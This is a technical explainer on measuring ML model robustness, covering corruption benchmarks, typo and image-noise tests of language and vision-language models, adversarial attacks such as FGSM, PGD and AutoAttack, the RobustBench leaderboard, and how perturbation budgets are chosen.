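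The gap between average and worst-case accuracy can be very large. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, tested RoBERTa-base, a language model, on labelling film reviews as positive or negative. They made at least 100 misspelt versions of each of 1,000 sentences, using fixed rules and no information from the model. The model labelled 95.3% of the original sentences correctly. At a low level of misspelling, it labelled 84.5% of the altered versions correctly on average, but it got every version right for only 13.5% of the sentences.

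The worst-case score depends on how many versions of each input the tester tries, because each extra version is another chance to fail. With only ten misspelled versions of each sentence, more sentences would probably have survived. A worst-case score should therefore be reported with the number of versions tried, just as an average should be with the list of corruptions.

### How text suites score their results

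Text suites differ in what they alter and what they count as a success. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which borrows pass-or-fail tests from software engineering. Some of its tests are short sentences with known answers, such as simple negations. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as a typing error or a different place name, and the model passes if its answer stays the same. In a directional test, the change should push the answer one way. For example, adding a complaint to a review shouldn't make the model's verdict more favourable. The tester reports the model's pass or failure rate separately for each skill.

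HELM, a broad evaluation of language models that Stanford researchers published in 2022, tests models on several variants of each question, with changes such as misspellings or different capitalisation. A model's score for a question is its lowest score on any variant, and HELM averages these scores over all the questions.

The methods can disagree completely about the same answers. Suppose a tester gives a model four versions of one positive review:

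| The model's four answers | Average accuracy | Worst case, as in HELM | Invariance test, as in CheckList |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive every time | 100% | Right | Pass |
| Positive three times, negative once | 75% | Wrong | Fail |
| Negative every time | 0% | Wrong | Pass |

The bottom row shows why an invariance test, like the robust ratio, should be reported alongside accuracy. Such a test is useful because it doesn't require labeled inputs. Hendrycks and Dietterich used a similar measure in ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C made of short image sequences with tiny changes between frames. When the picture's scale changed slightly, a ResNet-18's prediction changed from one frame to the next 15.6% of the time.

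*PromptRobust* alters the instruction instead. It adds misspellings, replaced words or irrelevant text to an instruction such as "Classify this review as positive or negative" and leaves the review unchanged. Much of the damage comes from programs that search for harmful changes, so the suite is closer to an attack than to ordinary typing mistakes. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper about AI legal help for people without lawyers, puts the resulting performance drops at roughly 20% to 33% and uses them to argue that legal AI will do worse with input from the public than with input from lawyers. The argument is plausible, but drops caused by deliberately harmful changes probably overstate the effect of accidental ones.

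### Results for recent models

The most capable models of 2025 still lost accuracy to simple typing noise. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and several open models in more than 1,800 runs. They altered words (typos, split words, extra spaces), padded prompts with stray characters, added context such as a persona, and paraphrased the questions. For each group of alterations, the table gives the drop under the most damaging one, in points, averaged over six multiple-choice tests:

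| Model | Word changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have lost less accuracy in ordinary use. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average drop under three word-level changes only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The drops were also uneven enough that a single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

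Combined alterations can reduce accuracy much more. Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with pairs of alterations on one general-knowledge test. Some pairs reduced its accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either alteration did alone, and the order of the two affected the result. Results for single alterations may therefore be a poor guide to messy real text, where typos, odd spacing and missing words occur together.

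Romanou and colleagues also calculate a brittleness score. They mark every answer as right (1) or wrong (0) and split the variance of these marks into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y)=V_{\text{item}}+V_{\text{prompt}},\qquad \text{brittleness}=\frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

The item part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the prompt part comes from a model answering the same question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. Brittleness was above 25% for the commercial models and around half for most of the open ones. A model can have high brittleness and still make few errors. Suppose a model always gets 990 of 1,000 questions right and gets each of the other ten right in half of their wordings. Its accuracy is 99.5%, but its brittleness is about 50%, because its few errors depend largely on wording. Each model answered each version only once, so some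 of the apparent brittleness may be random variation between runs.

The effect of noise also depends on the task. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested three families of open models with typos at rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. At 10%, Qwen models did almost as well as they did without typos on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. On school mathematics problems, their accuracy fell from around 40 to around 27 at the 70% rate. This difference may arise because a misread word in one step of a calculation can spoil every later step.

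*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar weakness in GPT-4o. With step-by-step reasoning, the model solved 90% of school mathematics problems as written and 70% after the researchers added typos. They used only 100 problems, so the second figure has a margin of error of about nine points either way. A 20-point drop is still unlikely to be due to chance, though a five-point drop could be.

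VLM-RobustBench tests models that answer questions about images in 133 settings, made up of 42 corruptions at three severities each, plus seven on-or-off changes such as mirroring. Saxena and colleagues used it to test 11 open models on 869 questions from MMBench, which depend heavily on the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which depend more on expert knowledge. Their results support their warning that mean accuracy can hide rare but serious failures. On MMBench, about 90% of the mild corruptions lowered Molmo2-8B's accuracy by one point or less. Six of the 133 settings reduced its accuracy by more than a tenth, and the worst reduced it from 88.4% to 54.5%. The most harmful settings mostly involved resampling or warping the picture. The largest of 133 measured drops tends to overstate the true drop a little, because chance affects which one is largest, but chance can't account for a loss of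 34 points.

How severe a corruption looked to people was a poor predictor of how much it lowered the models' scores. Across nine of the models, mild glass blur lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered them by only 1.6. A tester who checks only the strongest setting of each corruption could therefore miss a failure at the weakest one.

A model may also look robust because it hardly uses the image. Saxena and colleagues removed the images altogether and found that accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. They then divided each corruption's damage by the model's loss without images:

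$$\text{relative corruption error}=\frac{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{perturbed accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{accuracy without the image}}\times100\%$$

A value of 100% means the model does no better with the corrupted image than with no image. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B averaged −6.8%, so it did slightly better with corrupted images than with clean ones. Its accuracy with clean images was only 7.1 points higher than with no images, so the images gave little benefit for corruption to remove.

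A model can become less reliable even when corruption produces a real rise in its accuracy. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models under 19 corruptions at five severities. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy by turning wrong answers into right ones, while the models' confidence became a worse guide to whether they were correct. Sui and colleagues deliberately chose images on which corruption affected the models' answers, so the results show that this can happen but not how often it happens on ordinary images.

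### Deriving alterations from operating conditions

The operator of a camera drone can learn very little from a severity level of 3. The Natural Robustness Toolkit, or NRTK (2026), is open-source software that alters test images according to physical conditions, such as the camera's focal length or the state of the atmosphere. Version 1.0 came out in April 2026. According to Kitware's *NAML 2026* (2026), the toolkit grew out of a testing programme of the US defence department's AI office. It is meant for testers who must check a supplier's claims without seeing the model's internals or training data.

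NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* explains that ordinary image-editing libraries can rotate a picture or add noise, but don't model the sensor that took it. NRTK uses a physics library, pyBSM, to simulate how a sensor captures light, based on properties such as its focal length, aperture and pixel size. These properties affect how much detail an image contains. From a height of 1,000 metres, a 4-micrometre-wide pixel behind a 100-millimetre lens covers 4 centimetres of ground, so a car four metres long spans 100 pixels. Behind a 50-millimetre lens, the same pixel covers 8 centimetres and the car spans 50 pixels. A narrower aperture would also admit less light and blur fine detail.

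checkmaite's *NRTK Tutorial* describes the software's two main parts. A "perturber" makes one defined change, such as halving the brightness, and a "perturbation factory" produces a series of perturbers with one or more settings varied in steps. The tester runs the model at each step to find where accuracy becomes unacceptable. This gives operators a limit they can use, such as a maximum height or minimum light level, which an average over 15 corruptions can't provide.

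The limit is only as reliable as the simulation. *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* (RichardWebster and Veenhuis, 2026) presents the method as a complement to field data, which it describes as the gold standard but too expensive to collect for every condition. A sensible compromise is to use the simulation to find where the model starts to fail, then collect real images near that point.

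### Training on similar corruptions

A corruption score is weak evidence of how a model will handle unfamiliar conditions if the model has already trained on the corruptions in the test. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) ruled out training on any of the 75 test corruptions. The milder 2019 rule also permits training on other distortions, including uniform noise, which looks much like the Gaussian noise in the test. They also cite earlier experiments in which training on one type of blur didn't carry over well to other types, so a model that scores well on familiar corruptions may not do as well on new ones.

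One remedy is to hold some corruptions back. ImageNet-C includes four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation) that developers can use to tune a model without using the 15 in the test. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) describes a later benchmark, ImageNet-C̄, built from ten corruptions chosen to look as different as possible from those in ImageNet-C. A model that does well on ImageNet-C and badly on ImageNet-C̄ has probably learned to handle particular corruptions.

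The rule against training on the test corruptions became harder to apply once developers began training on huge collections of web images. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that these collections already contain blurred and compressed pictures, so most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to the models. Recent models score so highly on the older tests that nobody can tell whether they handle unexpected distortions better or have simply seen these ones before. LAION-C offers six artificial distortions designed to be absent from web data, and they proved difficult for models including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini. LAION-C will probably become less useful too, as its images spread online and enter later training sets.

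Models can also adapt during the test. Rusak and colleagues let a model adapt to the corrupted images without using their labels, and it reached an mCE of 22.0%. This result is useful for a factory camera with stable lighting, where the model has time to adapt, but it isn't comparable with the 62.2% of a ResNeXt-101 tested on the same images without adapting.

A developer who expects a corruption such as fog should train on it, and the resulting score is good evidence of how the model handles that corruption. The score becomes misleading when someone uses it to predict how the model will handle conditions the developer did not anticipate.

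### Alterations that change the right answer

In a robustness test, the tester assumes that altering the input doesn't change the correct answer. When it does, a correct response is marked as an error. Chen and colleagues give the example of a review that begins "I love the way", in which an attack program replaced "love" with "hate". A model that then labels the review negative is right but is scored as fooled. When they asked people to check the output of three such programs, on average only 25.5%, 20.0% and 31.5% of the altered texts, respectively, were valid.

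Image tests can also mark correct answers as wrong. In VLM-RobustBench, Saxena and colleagues altered the images but kept the questions and answers fixed. Mirroring a picture left to right lowered accuracy on MMBench by an average of 6.9 points, and inverting its colours lowered it by 10.1. If a question asks which object is on the left, or what colour a car is, the altered picture has a different correct answer. Some of those losses may therefore come from models that described the new picture accurately.

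The most direct remedy is to have people check the altered questions. For Brittlebench, three experts checked the four alterations most likely to affect meaning, labelling 35 samples for each combination of test and alteration. A language model also judged 100 samples per combination for every alteration. Overall, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the information needed to answer. Damaged questions are therefore unlikely to explain the drops of six to nine points under word changes.

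Moured and colleagues set the severity levels of CHAOS, their chart-reading test, by showing 42 participants charts at ten levels of damage, starting with the worst. The "easy" level is the highest at which at least 90% of participants could answer, and the "hard" level is the highest at which at least one could. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 72.5% on clean charts to 69.9% at the easy level and 45.5% at the hard level. The small fall at the easy level is a clear failure of robustness, because nearly everyone could still read those charts. The large fall at the hard level is more difficult to interpret, since most people may have failed there too. Severe fading, for instance, removed the colours needed to tell the lines apart.

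When human checks cost too much, the tester can give more weight to small changes, which are more likely to leave the correct answer unchanged. Chen and colleagues found that the size of the change predicted human judgements of validity better than automatic checks of grammar or similarity. Their final score is a weighted average over several levels of change, with half the weight on the mildest. For the misspelt film reviews, the score was 82.7% when they averaged over the versions of each sentence and 21.4% when they used only the worst version.

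## How is accuracy measured under attack?

Testers measure accuracy under attack by searching, image by image, for a change within the budget that makes the model fail. The share of images for which they find no such change approximates robust accuracy, the share that the model gets right under every change the budget allows.

The test on misspelt film reviews had only about a hundred versions of each sentence, so a computer could try them all. An image has far more versions within a typical budget.

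### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Digital images usually store each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255, the usual one for CIFAR-10, lets each number move up to 8 steps in either direction, so it can take as many as 17 values. A grey image of three pixels has up to 17³, or 4,913, allowed versions, and a tester could run the model on all of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and up to 17³⁰⁷² allowed versions, a number with 3,780 digits.

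Exact methods reason about the network's structure instead of trying every version of an input, but they don't scale to large networks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) note in *RobustBench* that the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. This means no known method stays fast on every case as networks grow.

Testers therefore rely on attacks, which can show that a model fails on an image but not that it is safe. Mathematical proofs have the opposite limitation, because an image without a proof may still be safe. The true value lies between the two:

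$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

The public leaderboard RobustBench lists one small CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%. These are the lower and upper limits on its true accuracy under attack, and they leave only about 40 of the 10,000 test images in doubt. Most models on the leaderboard have no certified accuracy to provide a useful lower limit, so their scores are only upper limits, which a better attack could lower.

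### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Most attacks use a loss function, a formula that turns the model's scores and the correct label into one number. This number rises as the model gets closer to a mistake, and its gradient shows whether to increase or decrease each pixel's value to raise the loss.

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the quick calculation that Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014. The attacker computes the gradient once, at the original image x, and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss L:

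$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, +1 or −1. This suits an L∞ budget, because changing every pixel by the same amount uses no more of the budget than changing one. If the gradient were the same everywhere within the budget, no other allowed change would raise the loss more than FGSM does.

In a real network the gradient varies from place to place. Consider an imaginary classifier for images of two pixels, with two possible labels. The original image is (0.50, 0.50) and ε is 0.10. If u and v are the changes to the two pixels, the correct label leads the wrong one by

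$$\text{lead}=0.32-3u-v+20uv$$

The model is right when the lead is above zero, so the attacker can use minus the lead as the loss. At the original image, brightening the first pixel reduces the lead at a rate of 3, and brightening the second reduces it at a rate of 1. FGSM therefore brightens both by 0.10, which gives (0.60, 0.60). The lead there is 0.32 − 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.12, so the attack has failed.

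The attack failed because of the last term, 20uv. Once the first pixel is more than 0.05 brighter, brightening the second one increases the lead again. FGSM calculates the gradient only at the starting point, where this effect is absent.

### Several steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient before each one. If a step takes a pixel outside the budget, the attacker moves it back to the nearest allowed value, which is the "projection" in the name. With a step size of α, each step is

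$$x_{t+1}=\text{Proj}\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\big)\Big)$$

With a step size of 0.04, PGD finds an error in the same two-pixel image:

| Step | Image | Lead | Direction of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.32 | Brighten both pixels |
| 1 | (0.54, 0.54) | 0.192 | Brighten both pixels |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.58) | 0.128 | Brighten the first, darken the second |
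| 3 | (0.60, 0.54) | 0.06 | Brighten the first, darken the second |
| 4 | (0.60, 0.50) | 0.02 | Brighten the first, darken the second |
| 5 | (0.60, 0.46) | −0.02 | None: the label is now wrong |

In step 3, the first pixel would have reached 0.62, so the projection moved it back to 0.60. The second pixel finishes darker than it started, although the gradient at the original image pointed toward making it brighter.

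### Steps, restarts and the loss function

The number and size of the steps can decide the result. If the tester had stopped the two-pixel attack after four steps, the image would have counted as a success for the model. An attack with ten steps of 0.001 would also have failed, because it can't move any pixel by more than 0.01. A report that a model "withstood PGD" should therefore give the number of steps and their size.

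A restart runs the attack again from a different, usually random, point within the budget. PGD chooses each small move based only on its current point, so it can get stuck where every small move would weaken the attack, even if an error exists elsewhere. A lucky start can also reduce the number of steps needed. In the two-pixel example, one PGD step from (0.56, 0.48) leads to (0.60, 0.44), where the lead is already −0.04.

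Restarts greatly lowered the score of a defence that Xiao and colleagues published in 2020. They reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, reduced to 18.50%. The score fell to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues ran one of the four attacks from 30 random starts instead of one.

The choice of loss function matters because PGD follows its gradient. The most common choice is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose a model's raw scores, before it converts them to probabilities, are 5 for the correct label and 3 and 1 for two others. The correct label gets a probability of 87%, and the cross-entropy is 0.14. Suppose the developer then multiplies all the raw scores by 100. The model still predicts the same label for every image, so it is no more robust than before. But the probabilities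 of the wrong labels are now so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero. The computed gradient is then also zero, so PGD stops changing the image.

The difference of logits ratio, or DLR, avoids this problem. It divides the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label by the gap between the highest and third-highest raw scores. In the example, that is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. After the multiplication it is 200 ÷ 400, which is still 0.5, so the attack can proceed as before.

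### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, combines four attacks so that the tester doesn't have to choose a step size or a loss function. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy loss and the other DLR loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error. Because it doesn't use gradients, it can find errors when the gradient is zero or misleading.

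Combining attacks lowers the measured accuracy because different attacks fail on different images. Suppose one attack breaks 400 of the ten-class classifier's 950 correct answers, leaving an accuracy of 55%. A second breaks 380, leaving 57%, but 50 of those 380 are on images that the first attack missed. Together they break 450 and leave 50%. Averaging the two scores would give 56%, which is too high because an attacker needs only one method to work. Croce and colleagues repeat this criticism of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark that averaged over attacks.

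AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, trying each one only on the images that the model still classifies correctly. In their software guide, Croce and colleagues demonstrate this on 50 images with a well-known CIFAR-10 model. Before the attack, the model classified 46 images correctly (92%). PGD with cross-entropy and automatic step sizes broke 19 of them, lowering accuracy to 54%, and the DLR version broke one of the remaining 27, lowering it to 52%. A plain PGD attack on the same images had left accuracy at 58%.

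The same model scores 59.53% on the full test set under all four attacks, although a stronger attack should give a lower score. The small sample explains this. With 50 images, a score near 60% has a standard error of about seven points, so the choice of images can change the score more than the choice of attack does. An attack gives a strict upper bound only for the images in the test.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) provides a larger comparison, scoring ImageNet models under both 100-step PGD and the stronger AutoAttack, with the same 1,000 images and the same budget. For 11 of these models, scores were 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack. Their ranking also changed. A WideResNet-50-2 beat a small vision transformer under PGD, 48.4% to 46.0%, but the transformer scored higher under AutoAttack, 43.1% to 42.4%.

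### How the public leaderboard works

Before common rules existed, developers of defences often attacked their own models and reported the accuracy that remained. Croce and colleagues found that many of those figures were far too high. The organisers of their leaderboard run AutoAttack on each model themselves, with full access to its parameters. The L∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, both taken from earlier research. Developers must publish a paper on their method and share the trained model, though not necessarily with the public. The organisers may temporarily list a developer's own AutoAttack result, marked as unverified.

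The leaderboard accepts only models that meet three conditions:

- Their gradients are generally not zero.
- They give the same output every time for the same input.
- They don't solve an optimisation problem while classifying an image.

Models that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without removing the errors. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard, since a model could break one and still be robust. They preferred reliable scores for fewer models, which seems the right choice for a ranking. A good AutoAttack score is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a model that the leaderboard would have rejected.

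AutoAttack also warns that a result may be unreliable if Square Attack, a random search, lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. A random search shouldn't find many errors that a search with full knowledge of the model has missed. The organisers also invite outsiders to attack the listed models, and rank the models by the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated.

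Attacks beyond AutoAttack have changed the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking. MeanSparse, a modified version of the leading model, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. A further attack, adapted to the component that MeanSparse adds, reduced the score to 73.10% and put it second. Another listed model fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses only the AutoAttack scores, so it still names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

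### The leading results

The table lists the top-ranked models and some others for comparison, using copies of the CIFAR-10 ranking from April 2026 and the ImageNet ranking from May 2026.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255** | | | |
| Leader: WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 78.7% |
| MixedNUTS (2024) | 95.19% | 69.71% | 73.2% |
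| Small network with certified accuracy (2020) | 44.73% | 32.64% | 73.0% |
| Early PGD-trained network (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 50.5% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0% |
| **ImageNet, ε = 4/255** | | | |
| Leader: Swin-L, trained with MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.0% | 0% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) names the same two leaders. The newest of the 186 robust models that Bunzel took from the leaderboard in July 2026 date from 2024, so progress on it seems to have slowed or moved elsewhere.

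Adversarial training has clearly worked within these budgets. Ordinary models lose all their correct answers under attack, while the CIFAR-10 leader loses about 21% of them. But changes of no more than 3% of the brightness range are enough to cause that loss, and attacks stronger than those now known could increase it.

The two leaders' retained accuracies are not comparable because ImageNet has a thousand classes, compared with CIFAR-10's ten, and its attack budget is half as large. Even on CIFAR-10 alone, MixedNUTS and the small certified network both retain about 73% of their accuracy, but MixedNUTS classifies more than twice as many images correctly under attack.

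Retained accuracy also leaves out the clean accuracy a model loses through adversarial training, because the ratio divides by the robust model's own clean accuracy. Bunzel compared each of 30 robust ImageNet models with a published result for the same design after ordinary training. On average, the robust models had a clean accuracy of 73.1%, 8.5 points below their ordinary counterparts, and a robust accuracy of 46.7%. They retained 64% of their own clean accuracy, but only 57% of the ordinary models'. The lower figure is more relevant to a company deciding whether to replace an ordinary model with a robust one.

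### Finding the smallest harmful change

Each of these scores applies to one budget. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change to each image that causes an error. It typically lowers its limit on the size of the change when it finds an error and raises the limit when it doesn't. In the two-pixel example, PGD found an error at an L∞ distance of 0.10, but the smallest change that causes an error has a distance of about 0.086. So no change within a budget of 0.08 causes an error on this image, but at least one within a budget of 0.09 does.

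Once the tester has a distance d(x) for every image, robust accuracy at any budget is simply the share of images with a distance greater than that budget:

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{number of images with } d(x)>\varepsilon}{\text{number of images}}$$

An image that the model gets wrong without any change has a distance of zero. Suppose an attack on two models finds these distances for ten images, in units of 1/255:

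| Model | Smallest harmful changes found | ε = 0 (clean) | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15 | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 0, 0, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 80% | 80% | 0% |

Model B retains 100% of its clean accuracy at 4/255 but none of it at 8/255, where model A still retains 44%. Model B ranks higher at the smaller budget and model A at the larger one, so testing at only one budget would not show that the ranking depends on the budget. Even the full curve gives only an upper bound on retained accuracy, because the attack may have missed a smaller harmful change.

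In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues tested this approach in July 2026 on 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, using 1,000 images for each. They started from seven minimum-norm attacks, with random restarts and with runs aimed at particular wrong labels. These labels only steered the search, since any error counted as a success. They measured effort in queries, where one query is either a forward pass through the network to get its scores or a backward pass to get a gradient.

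To decide how to divide the effort, Scionis and colleagues used 17 of the models. They repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack improved the combined result most per extra query, and saved the combinations that used 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They then compared these combinations with AutoAttack on the other 13 models. The table shows on how many of the 13 the largest combination was at least as strong:

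| Distance | Whole curve | Standard budget only | Average difference at the standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (sum of all changes) | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower than AutoAttack |
| L2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

The advantage was clearest under L2. For one ImageNet model, AutoAttack left a robust accuracy of 20.3% and the new combination left 15.5%, so the AutoAttack score was at least 4.8 points too high. Under L∞ at the standard budgets, AutoAttack remained slightly stronger on average. The large new set of attacks found little there that AutoAttack had missed, which gives some reassurance about the leading results above, because they use the same distance and budgets.

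The comparison of whole curves is less certain. AutoAttack gives one score per budget, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets for each model and drew straight lines between the results. Where the true curve falls below the straight line, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. Many of the differences under L∞ were only a few tenths of a point on a 100-point scale, and the straight lines could account for some of them.

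Scionis and colleagues also found that rankings depend heavily on the budget. As the budget varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under L∞. However, the researchers observed only one pair of models under L∞ that swapped order beyond the standard budget, so most of the L∞ ranking changes presumably happened at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy still has a large influence.

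One proposal is to rank models by the area under the whole curve, divided by the area for an imaginary model that does as well on each image as the best real model for that image. This avoids choosing a budget, but it counts budgets that may not matter to a particular user. As its proponents acknowledge, the area can't show whether a model is stronger against small changes or large ones, so the curve itself is more useful than the summary.

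The curves can also shorten testing. More queries can only lower a model's curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is below an established model's curve after 12,000, Scionis and colleagues would reject the new model without running the other 8,000. That is sensible for ranking models under a fixed set of attacks, but it doesn't prove that the established model is more robust, because its curve is an upper bound too. All seven attacks rely on gradients, so a model with masked gradients could keep a high curve until someone attacks it by other means.

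## How large a perturbation should a test allow, and of what kind?

A perturbation budget should cover the input changes likely to occur in deployment, but exclude any that would alter the correct answer. Most published image tests instead use a few values that researchers take from earlier papers.

### Where the customary budgets come from

The L∞ budgets for MNIST and CIFAR-10 became standard through *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which established PGD training. The paper lets the attacker change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.3 on MNIST, where it runs from 0 to 1, and by up to 8 on CIFAR-10, where it runs from 0 to 255. Its stated principle is that the allowed changes should capture perceptual similarity between images, which is sensible but doesn't determine either number.

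Later papers mostly justify their perturbation budgets by convention. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, for example, uses 8/255 because it is "the most commonly adopted threat model" for such tests. Croce and colleagues also took their leaderboard's budgets from earlier work, including 4/255 for ImageNet, but they add that researchers chose these budgets so that the true label should stay the same.

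The MNIST budget is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 one, probably because handwritten digits tolerate more. Most pixels in a digit are nearly black or nearly white. After a change of 0.3, a black pixel is at most 0.3 and a white one at least 0.7, so rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 could restore the digit. Other images don't have this gap between dark and light pixels. *Beneficial Perturbations Network for Defending Adversarial Examples* (2020) applied the same 0.3 to FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and found that even people had difficulty classifying the results.

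A budget of 0.3 is also near the limit of the standard training method. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) retrained the MNIST network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 and had no success above 0.3. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) puts the limit at about 0.35 and proposes initialising the network differently to get past it. A budget at which training works is convenient for research, but it may have little to do with the perturbations a deployed model will encounter.

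The customary budgets for different distances allow changes of different sizes. The leaderboard's L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Moving all 3,072 numbers of an image by the L∞ budget of 8/255 produces an L2 distance of 1.74, more than three times as much. An L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over the image moves each number by only 2.3/255. A model that retains more accuracy under the L2 test than under the L∞ test may do so only because the L2 test allows a smaller change.

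### The same model at several budgets

Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a perturbation budget of 0.3. Its clean accuracy was 98.8%, and their strongest attack at that budget reduced this to 89.3%, so the network retained 90% of its accuracy. In their plot, accuracy is the same or higher at smaller budgets and drops sharply just above 0.3. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that a model trained this way has very little robustness at 0.4. A tester could therefore report excellent retention or almost none for the same network, depending on whether the chosen budget was below or above the drop.

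A model trained to resist perturbations up to a given budget can't be expected to do well beyond it, so a score at that budget alone is flattering. Carlini and colleagues ask testers to justify their choice of budget and to plot the attack's success rate at increasing budgets until it reaches 100%.

Testing at two budgets is a compromise that takes less computation. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), which studies attacks limited by the total size of all pixel changes, uses budgets of 2 and 4 for ordinary CIFAR-10 models. For robust models the pairs vary, from 2 and 4 for one CIFAR-10 network to 4 and 12 for two others. The study therefore interprets results at the extra budgets separately for each model and doesn't pool them into a general comparison of low and high budgets.

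### The right answer must not change

An L∞ test makes no sense with a budget above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier has to give the grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right on at most a tenth of the test set. They mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. That paper used FGSM, the one-step method, which evidently failed to find the grey image.

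The right answer can change with perturbations well below 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues looked for alterations within the budget that would make people see a different digit. For each test image, a program found the most similar image of another digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it as a guide for altering the original. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

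| L∞ budget | Method | Digits that people relabelled | Highest possible score for a classifier that agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% | 79% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% | 74% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% | 63% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% | 12% |

The last column follows because the test still expects the original labels, so a classifier that agrees with people gets every relabelled digit wrong. The 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues reported at 0.3 is higher than such a classifier could score, so most people would probably call some of the network's "robust" answers wrong. The samples were only 50 to 100 digits, but the search may also have missed some label-changing versions, in which case the classifier's maximum score would be even lower.

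Tramèr and colleagues tested this on the digits that people relabelled at 0.3. An ordinary network's predictions matched the new labels 33% of the time. The predictions of the network trained to resist changes of 0.3 never matched them, because it had learned to give the same answer despite changes of that size, including those that turned one digit into another.

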